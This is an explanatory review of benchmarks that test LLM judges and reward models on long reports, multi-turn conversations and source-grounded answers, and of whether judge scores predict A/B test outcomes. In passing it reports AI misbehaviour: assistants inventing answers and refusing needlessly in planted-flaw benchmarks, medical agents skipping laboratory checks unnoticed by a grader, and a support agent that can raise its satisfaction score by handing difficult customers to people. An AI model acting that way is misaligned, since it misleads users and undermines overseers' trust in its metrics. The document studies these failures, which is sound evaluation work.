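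Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Long-form RewardBench*. They generated responses of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then made two versions of each, one with a false or harmful statement and one with an acceptable statement in the same place. Their total of 7,200 pairs implies that the versions in each pair differ in only one place. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000–2,000 tokens but became less accurate as length increased, and it missed errors in the middle of a response more often than errors near either end.

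Length affected an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model much less, but the model was better at detecting errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later. These results show that length alone can make errors harder to find, at least for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They cover only two models, and finding a planted statement is simpler than judging a report's argument.

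Length can also make a poor report look thorough. In one LongJudgeBench example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token report explained the software and general methods at length but spent only a few sentences on orientation, the main difficulty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and experts gave it 5.87. Inflated scores like this matter most when a team uses a fixed threshold to accept or reject reports.

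*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges tended to rank longer medical answers higher. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.3 places higher on one dataset and 1.7 to 3.0 places higher on another, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the prompt. Some of this may reflect useful extra information rather than bias.

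### Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues' main benchmark is closer in design to RewardBench 2. It has 1,584 items covering general questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics, with responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. The judge must choose a correct response over an incorrect one in mathematics, and one good response over three worse ones in the other four categories. Random guessing would score about 32% overall.

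The highest score was 74.9%, from a 3-billion-parameter reward model in Skywork's newer series. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 74.4%. The 22 models that Huang and colleagues list average 70% on the long benchmark and 72% on RewardBench 2. That gap is small, although they conclude that reward models do much worse on long responses than on short ones. Scores on the original RewardBench are much higher, but it has only two candidates per item.

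The order of the models changed more than the average did. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.6. GPT-4.1 rose from 12th on RewardBench 2 to second on the long benchmark, while a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from ninth to 21st. The comparison covers only the top performers on the long benchmark, and including weaker models would probably raise the correlation. But for a team choosing among strong models, the RewardBench 2 ranking would be only a rough guide.

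Overall scores also hide large differences between tasks. The top-ranked Skywork model scored 87.5% on general questions, where most models scored below 62%, but its 57.3% on answers based on retrieved documents was the lowest of all 22 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90% in mathematics, while most reward models scored around 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that LLM judges can reason through a solution before giving a verdict.

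The main objection to the benchmark is that language models produced the labels for every subject except mathematics. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen response beat all three others. Scores in those subjects therefore measure agreement with these two models, which may differ from people in the same ways as the judges under test. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have benefited from making the labels, since it scored the lowest of the 22 judges tested, at 60.9%. The chosen responses in those four subjects are also 33–55% longer on average than the rejected ones, so a judge that favours length could score well.

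Developers may not need long training examples to build a reward model for long responses. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and LLM judges on preference data from four length ranges. The reward models performed about equally well with each range, while the judges tended to do better after training on longer responses.

### Newer judges on whole reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest judges in November 2026. Users of its website upload data with a question, then choose between two reports without knowing which models wrote them. The reports average 13 pages and about 3,200 words. On 500 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro agreed with the user 66–67% of the time. Each pair received only one human vote, so the results don't show how often two users would have agreed.

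Users seemed to favor reports with more figures more strongly than the judges did. When one report had more figures, users chose it 70% of the time and judges chose it 57% of the time. This difference may not hold more widely, because the 500 pairs don't look like a representative sample. In the full set of 2,038 votes, the report with more figures won only 57% of the time.

In 37 cases, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, while users chose it in 41%. The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, which partly explains why they chose it so often. If they were right about correctness, their choices may be a better guide to accurate analysis than user votes, but would mislead a team trying to predict which report users will choose.

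Experts often disagree about reports too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked reports from six research systems, taking 45–50 minutes for every three reports. Two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs, partly because a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as disagreement. The benchmark's score, which combines an LLM judge's ratings of coverage, relevance and citations, agreed with experts on 52%. Six other runs with Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 judges gave 52–57%, so changing the judge made little difference.

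When the two experts agreed, the benchmark's score matched them more often, on 62% of pairs. Its Kendall correlation with the experts was higher for the average scores of the six systems (0.40) than for individual reports (0.25). With so few systems, leaving out just one, Elicit, raised the system-level correlation to 0.70. The experts rated Elicit's reports lower than the judge did, perhaps because the team's reformatting had made them less appealing.

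Hwang and colleagues also conclude that LLM judges agree more with people who know a field generally than with specialists on the exact question. Agreement on overall preferences was 65% with the generalists (60 pairs) and 57% with the specialists (75 pairs). With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Literature reviews are a clearer case of LLM judges falling short of experts. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared reviews in their own fields and ranked human drafts first among ten sources for overall usefulness, ahead of GPT-5.2 and several research agents. Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model used as a judge, ranked human drafts eighth. It agreed with experts on 61% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 86%. It agreed with another LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 75%, so agreement between the judges did not show that they matched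 the experts.

Newer judges did much better on the same task. The rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the ten sources was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges past comparisons with expert verdicts, and research gaps that experts had identified, raised these to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98. Random examples raised Qwen's correlation to only 0.63, so the choice of examples mattered. However, Zhao and colleagues drew the examples and the test cases from the same 500 comparisons, and the same ten sources wrote the drafts. The judges may have learned which sources' style tends to win, which would help less with a new system.

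Two small tests of more recent models are also encouraging. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched 68% of 50 expert votes on ten pairs of research reports, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas with those of three experts. The correlation was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 between experts, and weaker judges agreed with the experts less. But scoring research ideas doesn't test whether a judge can follow a long report.

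Higher figures can come from an easier test. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) showed people a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria on long reports, and they called them reasonable 97.5% of the time. They might not have given the same scores themselves. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may accept it without looking for what the judge missed, especially when checking a claim means rereading thousands of words. In a stricter test, *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared rubric-based scores with independent expert assessments of 72 reports from six agents. The rank correlations were 0.78–0.83, so a detailed rubric can track expert opinion quite closely.

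Judging may become harder as reports improve. *Autorubric* (2026) measured how closely Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on whether research reports met individual criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.65 for reports from Grok 3, clearly the weakest of three systems, but 0.40 for reports from Gemini Deep Research, the strongest.

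## Do results on single turns hold for conversations and source documents?

High scores on single answers carry over only roughly to conversations. The model that led a May 2026 conversation benchmark was also near the top on single answers, but several others ranked differently. Judges have also struggled to compare answers based on documents, although some of their lowest scores reflect unreadable output or a preference for longer answers. A judge has to read the earlier messages to assess a customer chat and the article to assess a summary, but most judge benchmarks include neither. Very few published tests use real conversations.

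### Faults that a single turn cannot contain

Suppose an assistant calls diet "the primary factor" in a disease in its second reply and "one of several factors" in its fifth. Either reply would look fine alone, so a judge has to compare them to detect the contradiction. Or suppose a user asks at the start for only the limitations of a study, and after three good replies the assistant begins to explain the methods again.

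*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes similar faults in agents at Meta that answer customers for businesses. An agent may ask for an order number the customer has already given, go back on a promise, or fail to notice that a customer is repeating a question because nobody has answered it.

A judge can't detect some other faults without a source document. For example, it needs a shop's delivery policy to check the claim "We ship to that address in three days." *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, distinguishes between what a supplied source supports and what is true in the world. A summary can add a true fact that the article doesn't contain, or faithfully repeat the article's mistake. If the task is to stick to the article, a judge should reject the added fact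 and accept the repeated mistake, but a judge that relies on its general knowledge would do the opposite.

### How RankJudge builds and scores a pair

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of paired conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. For each pair, the researchers pick a document, a style of user, one of seven flaws and the turn where the flaw will occur. GPT-5.5 then plans and writes both conversations.

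In the worse conversation, the assistant shows the flaw only in the chosen turn. In the better one, the user creates the same difficulty and the assistant handles it well. If the flaw is a made-up answer, for example, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover. The worse assistant invents an answer, while the better one says the document doesn't have one. A judge therefore can't identify the worse conversation from the user's questions alone.

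GPT-5.5 also checks the results. Given the intended flaw, it verifies that the flaw appears only in the chosen turn and that the document supports every other claim. Of 1,200 planned pairs, 821 passed. The team removed 118 on which every judge got the same result, 17 that failed a human audit and the 34 hardest of the rest, which left 652.

A judge reads two conversations and must identify the better one, the turn that contains the flaw, and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three answers are right. For five-turn conversations, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right (1/2 × 1/5 × 1/7), compared with 1 in 2 for an ordinary pairwise comparison.

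Only two of the seven flaws, contradicting an earlier reply and forgetting an earlier instruction, need more than one turn. They account for 167 of the 652 pairs, or 26%. The other five could all appear in a single-turn benchmark with documents: evasive answers, disorganised answers, made-up answers, needless refusals and failures to ask what an ambiguous question means. But the judges' results differed more often on the two conversational flaws than on made-up answers. All judges got the same result on only 8 of the 182 pairs with conversational flaws that passed GPT-5.5's checks, compared with 52 of 156 for made-up answers.

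### Which judges did well on conversations?

Tang, Liu and colleagues rate the 21 judges and the pairs on a scale like the one used in chess. The ratings use the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, so the gap between a judge's rating and a pair's gives the chance that the judge gets the pair fully right. A judge rated 400 points above a pair has 10 to 1 odds of doing so.

The median pair with a needless refusal has a difficulty rating of 849, while the median pair with a missing request for clarification has a rating of 1525. Claude Haiku 4.5 is rated 1505, so it would get about 98% of typical pairs with a needless refusal right, and about 47% of those with a missing request for clarification.

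Five of these judges also have JudgeBench scores from Norman and colleagues' study of single answers:

| Judge | JudgeBench kappa | RankJudge rating | RankJudge rank (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 1959 | 1 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.715 | 1184 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.653 | 1505 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 1631 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.545 | 1307 | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on both, but Minimax falls from second of the five to last. The margin of error on Minimax's rating is about 40 points, so chance doesn't explain the drop. Different settings might explain some of it, because Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning for several judges, while Tang, Liu and colleagues left it at the provider's default.

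Weak judges often mislabeled flaws. In particular, they overused the label "evasion", exceeding its true share by up to 42 percentage points. Dropping the flaw type from the scoring barely changed the ranking of the judges (rank correlation 0.97). Both scoring methods required a judge to find the right turn, so neither measures how often it chose the better conversation regardless of whether it found that turn.

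The ratings also depend on which model wrote the conversations. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 dropped from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. Tang, Liu and colleagues call this self-preference, but one model writes both conversations in each pair, so the judges can't simply be preferring their own text to another model's. A model may be better at recognising and naming flaws it wrote itself.

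Brief reasoning can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main test, because Opus 4.7 came third on its own conversations with the original prompt. The team suggests that it reasons too little before it answers, since it used 549 tokens per pair and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1,723. Four rewritten prompts failed to close the gap.

For 100 of the pairs, the team also had judges score each conversation separately out of 10, as a live monitor usually has to. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversation more than 4 points higher on average, while the gap was under 1 point for the three weakest judges. The ranking of judges was similar to the ranking from pairwise comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

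### ContextualJudgeBench

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges on answers and summaries based on a supplied text. It has 2,000 response pairs in eight groups of about 250. The texts average about 1,000 tokens and the responses about 100.

The judge has to apply four criteria in a fixed order:

1. If one response refuses to answer and the other doesn't, the judge decides whether the text contains an answer. If it does, the refusal loses, and if not, the refusal wins.
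2. If both responses answer, the one that stays closer to the text wins.
3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

The order determines which answer ranks higher when separate scores would not, such as when one answer is more thorough but includes an invented detail. It is a policy choice, and another company might prefer a different order.

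As on JudgeBench, a judge must be right in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. The best of 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. The table compares it with SFRJudge-70B, the best fine-tuned judge, and MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model trained only to check whether a text supports a claim:

| What separates the two responses | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, text has the answer | 96% | 88% | 94% |
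| Refusal, text lacks the answer | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84% | 61% | 83% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59% | 55% | 70% |
| Completeness, question answering | 48% | 41% | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 64% | 53% | – |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15% | 45% | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27% | 36% | – |

The two conciseness groups lower o1's average, which would be 67% without them. On conciseness in question answering, o1 did worse than guessing because it kept choosing the longer response, which averages 281 tokens against 116 for the shorter one. Many of the longer responses are good answers into which a model has inserted quotations from the text, and some users would welcome those quotations.

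The low score on justified refusals matters more for a product that answers questions from company files. In only about half of these pairs, o1 preferred an honest "the text doesn't say" to an invented answer regardless of which came first. A team that used such a judge to select responses or train a model could reward invented answers.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the explanations that six of the judges gave for their correct verdicts. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when a verdict counted as correct only if its explanation used the right criterion. The judges mostly used the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but not for completeness and conciseness. Telling a judge which single criterion to apply helped only slightly overall, so the fixed order of criteria isn't the main difficulty.

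Combining judges didn't help much either. A vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten verdicts from one judge brought little improvement. The three judges agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

These scores are from early 2025, and o1 is now several generations old, so its 55% is weak evidence of what the best judges of December 2026 could do. In RankJudge, made-up answers were among the easiest flaws for the 2026 judges to catch.

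### Models trained only to check sources

MiniCheck-7B beat o1 on the faithfulness of summaries, 70% to 59%, and nearly matched it on question answering. The comparison favors MiniCheck because, like the reward models on JudgeBench, it is unaffected by the order of the responses and would score 50% by guessing. Its narrow training also hurt it on questions that the text couldn't answer, where it scored 20%, perhaps because a sentence such as "the text doesn't say" has no direct support in the text.

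Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, ran a larger test of the same skill. People had marked whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries in several languages. Judgments from mT5-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this task, had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments. The best of the LLM judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.50.

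The fine-tuned model was trained on labels from the same dataset, so it could have learned the raters' habits as well as how to do the task. The LLM judges had only the instructions given to the human raters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while two human raters agreed on 73%, so the two models probably interpret the instructions similarly to each other but differently from the raters. The LLM judges did beat a model trained on general examples of one text following from another, so training on labels from the task itself seems to matter more than using a specialised model.

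A much smaller model can also compete when the task is narrow. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o at choosing the better of two similar translations from English into German (68% to 61%) and Chinese (86% to 80%). GPT-4o won by 12 points on translations from German into English and by 18 points on translations from Chinese into English. Gehrmann points out that researchers who build reward models rarely test them against older metrics like this one, so a leaderboard of LLM judges may omit the best tool for a narrow task.

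### What happens as the source gets longer?

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and LLM judges on questions with up to 128,000 tokens of supplied text. Its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, covers tasks such as answering questions, summarising and citing sources. Several models wrote responses to each question, and automatic measures determined which was better. For summaries, the measure was ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with a reference summary in the same order, so a good summary in different words could lose.

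In a first test with four judges, the team reports nearly perfect accuracy for the best judge on texts of under 1,000 tokens and less than 50% for all four at 4,000. The results on a wider range of tasks are less uniform. The table shows accuracy on pairs, by length of the supplied text:

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
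| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 41% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Con-J-7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Con-J-7B after long-text training | 65% | 55% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 74% |

A judge that guessed would be right half the time, so poor judgement doesn't explain scores far below 50%. Tang, Ji and colleagues attribute them to output in the wrong format. Some judges also can't process so much text. OffsetBias-8B has a limit of 8,000 tokens, according to Xu and colleagues, and it scores zero at 16,000 tokens and above.

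Two large judges did best on the longest texts, perhaps because the questions at that length are easier or because the better response has an obvious feature unrelated to the text. The benchmark therefore doesn't show judgement declining steadily as texts grow. Many judges do stop giving usable verdicts, however, and short benchmarks don't reveal this. OffsetBias-8B, for example, scored 82% on RewardBench. Across the eight untrained judges compared on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between RewardBench and the long pairs is about 0.64, partly because the two judges that failed completely on long texts were also weak on RewardBench.

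The team needed reliable verdicts to train judges for long texts, but even strong models fail at those lengths. It therefore picked out the passages relevant to a question and had a strong model judge the responses against those alone. It then put the discarded passages back until the text reached the target length, and kept the verdict. The judges trained on these examples, then went through a second round of training that taught them to give explanations consistent with their verdicts.

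The training raised Con-J-7B's average on the long pairs from 31% to 58% without meaningfully changing its RewardBench score. Most of that gain came from the model producing readable verdicts again. Its score didn't change on the two shortest groups, where its verdicts were already readable, and between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens it only recovered to about chance. Qwen3-8B improved from 38% to 62% but lost 3 points on RewardBench. Selene-8B had scored above 50% at every length before training and still gained 7 points, so some judges learned more than the output format.

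The trained Con-J judge was also used to select training data. A model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 prompts with long texts, the judge picked one from each pair, and the model trained on the chosen responses. The model then improved on a separate set of long-text tasks. It didn't improve when a reward model made for short texts picked the responses instead. This is one experiment with one judge, but it tests the judge in a practical use and not just on a benchmark.

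### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All the flaws in RankJudge were planted deliberately, as were many of those in ContextualJudgeBench. Planting flaws makes precise labels easy to produce. Belikova and Rykov warn that it also determines which errors a test contains, so a high score may not apply to errors that models make on their own.

Each pair of conversations in RankJudge has one planted flaw in one turn, and the document supports everything else. In a real comparison, both conversations may have faults, so the judge has to decide, for example, whether a forgotten instruction is worse than a vague answer, which RankJudge doesn't test. But the flawed turn had to match the others in tone and length, which makes the flaw harder to spot than many natural ones.

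The team also read 120 of the pairs and found problems with the labels of 17 (14%), though in some of these only the type of flaw was in doubt. The problems were concentrated among the hardest pairs, so the team dropped the hardest 5%, but the hardest pairs are also those that would best tell strong judges apart.

ContextualJudgeBench allows a rough comparison of planted and natural errors. Its summaries contain errors that people had marked in existing model output, while a model wrote many of its faulty answers to questions. On faithfulness, o1 scored 84% on question answering, where the errors were partly planted, and 59% on summaries. On completeness, it scored 48% on question answering and 64% on summaries. The texts and tasks also differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of planting errors, but they don't support the idea that planted errors are always easier to detect.

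A grader can also detect most faults in a test but miss the kind that occurs in practice. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in the records of medical AI agents. The original benchmark's grader caught 91% of them, and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%. But the grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The researchers also ran a rule-based checker on 587 unmodified records that the grader had accepted. It flagged nine, and in all nine the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result. Searching only accepted records favours faults that the grader misses, but the 91% detection rate still did not reveal this gap.

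Faults that occur naturally are also often rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews of research papers and found invented claims in 20 of them, or 1.7%. By contrast, every pair in RankJudge contains a flaw.

Generated test sets can also contain accidental flaws. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a case in which a token limit cut off the wrong answer in every Turkish item from one of the two models that generated the items. Four separate checks missed the truncation. A judge could have scored well on those items by rejecting any answer that stopped mid-sentence.

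Planted flaws are still useful for testing whether a judge can find where a conversation went wrong. In *DialFork* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B and human annotators identified the turn where a fault began in 25 conversations. Agreement was 0.82 between the judge and a person and 0.89 between two people, where 1 is perfect. With so few conversations, the difference could be due to chance.

### Tests on real conversations

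Published tests of judges on live multi-turn traffic are scarce. Luo and Gao report one from Meta, where a panel of LLM judges checks conversations between customers and business agents. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as an invented fact or a skipped procedure, and fixed rules combine their verdicts. The overall result has to distinguish failures where the agent could have helped but didn't from those where the business never supplied the information.

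Human auditors labelled a sample of conversations independently. Luo and Gao then calculated sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information:

| | Agent at fault | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, first audit | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Judges, final audit | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| People working with the judges, final audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

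The panel had been in use for over a year before its first audit, and the scores of its individual judges had looked acceptable. But its overall verdict on whether the agent was at fault was no better than chance. A single judge's flag is enough to blame the agent, so small errors can add up, as with the criteria in Legal Research Bench.

The later improvement can't be credited to better judges alone, because Meta also revised its guidelines, retrained its reviewers and corrected some of the reference labels over the same period. Luo and Gao's results come from one company and have no margins of error, but they do show that human reviewers also make mistakes. In deciding whether one agent had completed the customer's task, the judges were right in 76% of conversations, human reviewers in 68%, and the two together in 82%. For a second agent, judges and reviewers were each right in 75% of conversations,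 and together in 82%.

LLM judges agree with people much more closely when given a rubric for each conversation. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tests voice assistants on spoken conversations of several turns, each with its own rubric. Six LLM judges applied the rubrics to 1,712 items that people had also graded, and their agreement with the human grades ranged from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.81, compared with 0.44 on MT-Bench, where it had to choose between two answers without a rubric. A rubric can show the judge which earlier detail matters, and finding that detail is a large part of judging a conversation. A product team can write such rubrics for a fixed set of test conversations, but not for each new conversation with a customer.

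## Do changes in offline judge scores predict changes in product outcomes?

Scoring a proposed change with a judge takes minutes, while an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do, often takes a week. A company can safely skip the A/B test only if changes that raise the judge's score also tend to raise the outcome it cares about, such as solved problems or return visits. At a few companies, changes that raised the score did tend to improve the outcome, mostly when the new version was a large improvement or the team had calibrated its scores against earlier A/B tests. In other tests, the scores had almost no relation to what users did.

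### Four claims about a judge

In the Spotify paper *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) separates four claims a team might make about a judge. The examples in the table concern a customer-support agent. The judge marks whether each reply resolves the customer's problem, and the company wants more problems solved within seven days without a transfer to a person.

| Claim | What the evidence compares | Example |
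|---|---|---|
| Agreement on outputs | Verdicts on the same replies | The judge and a support expert give the same verdict on 90% of replies |
| Agreement on systems | Rankings of different models | The judge ranks five models in the same order as people do |
| A link within one trial | Scores and outcomes of individual users in one A/B test | The score accounts for the new version's whole effect on customers |
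| A link across changes | Effects on the score and on the outcome, over many A/B tests | Changes that raised the score more also solved more problems |

Most judge benchmarks measure agreement on individual outputs, and some studies measure agreement on how systems rank. Neither kind of agreement is enough to justify a release. For example, a new prompt might make an agent's replies more complete. The judge and the experts may agree that the replies are better, but customers may stop reading halfway and solve no more problems than before.

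Agreement on systems can mislead because models often differ far more than two versions of a product do. Schultzberg gives an example in which mixing different kinds of change creates a correlation between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while model swaps raise both by 3. Within each group, effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and the score has no relation to the outcome. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for, is then zero within each group. For equal numbers of both together, it is 0.81, but the score still wouldn't help a team predict how its next prompt edit will compare with other prompt edits.

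A link between score and outcome within one trial doesn't show that the score will predict the effects of other changes either. Suppose two changes, tested in separate trials, each raise the average score by 1 point, but each extra point improves the outcome in the first trial and worsens it in the second. The score fully accounts for the effect in both trials, yet we can't tell whether a third change that raises the score by 1 point will help. Conversely, score and outcome may rise by the same amount in every trial even though scores for individual users are too noisy to account for the effect.

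A team needs to predict whether a change with a known effect on the judge score will improve the product outcome. Only the relationship between changes in scores and changes in outcomes addresses this directly. The team can learn that relationship only from past changes that it both scored and tested on users, and can apply it to the next change only if that change resembles them.

### Noise and unequal judge error

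Estimating that link is difficult because both effects come with measurement error. The judge scores a limited set of test cases, and an A/B test includes a limited number of users. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects on the judge's score have a variance of 4 across past changes, and measurement error adds 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09. A true squared correlation of 0.6 then shrinks to:

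$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful judge. Schultzberg recommends estimating the error variances and subtracting them. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5, and as much noise as signal, uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and corrected estimates averaged 0.53. The corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17, and few teams have 200 comparable A/B tests.

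The correction also assumes that errors in the score and the outcome are unrelated, which may not hold if the judge scores the same live sessions that supply the outcome data. A correlation of 0.3 between the two errors raised the corrected estimate from about 0.6 to 0.86, which would make the judge look much more useful than it is.

A different problem arises when the judge is less accurate on one version than on the other. Equal error rates only shrink the measured gap, but unequal ones can reverse it:

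| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly good | 63% | 65% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 87% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The judge passes 58.55% of the old replies (0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37%) and 58.30% of the new ones (0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35%). It reports a loss of 0.25 points even though the share of good replies rose by 2.0 points, because it passes 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one. If it had passed 90% from both, it would have reported a gain of 1.7 points. Adding test cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

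A new model that writes in an unfamiliar style could plausibly cause such a difference in sensitivity. People can detect it by labelling replies from both versions, but they would have to label nearly 900 good replies from each version to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 3 points.

### How many A/B tests could a judge replace?

Schultzberg turns the link across changes into a rule with three outcomes. The team releases a change if the chance that it brings no improvement is at most 10%, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise. The table applies the rule to the running example, with different strengths of link:

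| True squared correlation | Rise in score needed for release | Share released | Share dropped | Share still needing an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 points | 14% | 6% | about 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with a very strong link, more than half of all changes would still need an A/B test. The figures also assume that the team knows the exact strength of the link and that effects follow a normal distribution. In one simulation where a fifth of the changes came from a group with a weaker link, the rule released changes that brought no improvement 26% of the time, rather than the intended 10%.

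Using the rule also makes it harder to check whether it still works, because changes released without an A/B test produce no outcome data. Schultzberg simulated a product in which large gains in score stopped leading to better outcomes. The share of releases that didn't help rose to 31%, but monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the problem in fewer than 2% of runs. Running A/B tests on a random 40% of the releases detected it in 96% of runs.

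Schultzberg also tried the method on real headline tests that the media site Upworthy ran on its readers between 2013 and 2015, comparing different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Over 183 headline changes, the squared correlation between the change in rating and the change in click rate was 0.023 after correction for noise. Measurement noise was too small to explain the weak correlation. The estimated threshold for release was a rise of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every change to an A/B test.

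This is a weak test of judges in general because the judge was instructed to favour headlines that don't hold back the point to attract clicks, and holding it back can make people click. A judge that rated how tempting each headline was might have predicted clicks better. The test still shows that a precise, repeatable score can be almost useless for predicting a particular outcome.

### Support agents at Nubank

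The most prominent favourable result comes from Nubank, a Latin American bank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between judge scores and customer satisfaction for an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The judges check for specific faults, such as mishandling a request for a replacement card or misreading delivery data. Nubank measures satisfaction by transactional net promoter score (tNPS), using a survey that asks customers just after a support conversation whether they would recommend the service.

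The correlation is based on 11 versions of one agent, including the baseline. The two versions with the largest offline gains cut the average failure rate by 20–25 percentage points and raised tNPS by about 37 points. A version with almost no offline gain had almost no gain in tNPS. The paper plots these results but doesn't report a correlation coefficient. With only ten versions after the baseline, if the measured correlation were 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 0.95.

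Nubank used the judges' scores to screen out unpromising versions before they reached customers. Narrowing the range of scores usually weakens a correlation, so it probably doesn't explain the strong pattern. The remaining range was still wide, from almost no improvement to 25 points. But nobody knows whether the rejected versions would have done badly with customers. Selection can also distort the correction for noise. In an example from Schultzberg, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears to be 1 when the log contains only changes with above-average scores.

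A more serious limitation is that the versions differ so much. The baseline could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person, while later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards. Almost any sensible measure would detect improvements that large. The results provide less evidence about whether the judges could predict the effect of a smaller change, such as a reworded instruction. Versions also improved over time, and any two measures that rise with each round of work would be correlated.

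Nubank's other agents show that a given offline gain has no fixed value in customer satisfaction:

| Agent | Change in judged failures (percentage points) | Change in tNPS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | −20 to −25 | +37 |
| Debt management | −3.5 | +40 |
| Credit limit | −15 for account context, −11 for empathy | +4.5 |

The agents have different judges, so their failure rates aren't strictly comparable, but a team that predicted the credit-limit agent's effect from the card-delivery results would have greatly overestimated it. Some of the variation may come from factors that don't show up in the replies a judge scores. For example, Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its own tNPS by passing difficult customers to people.

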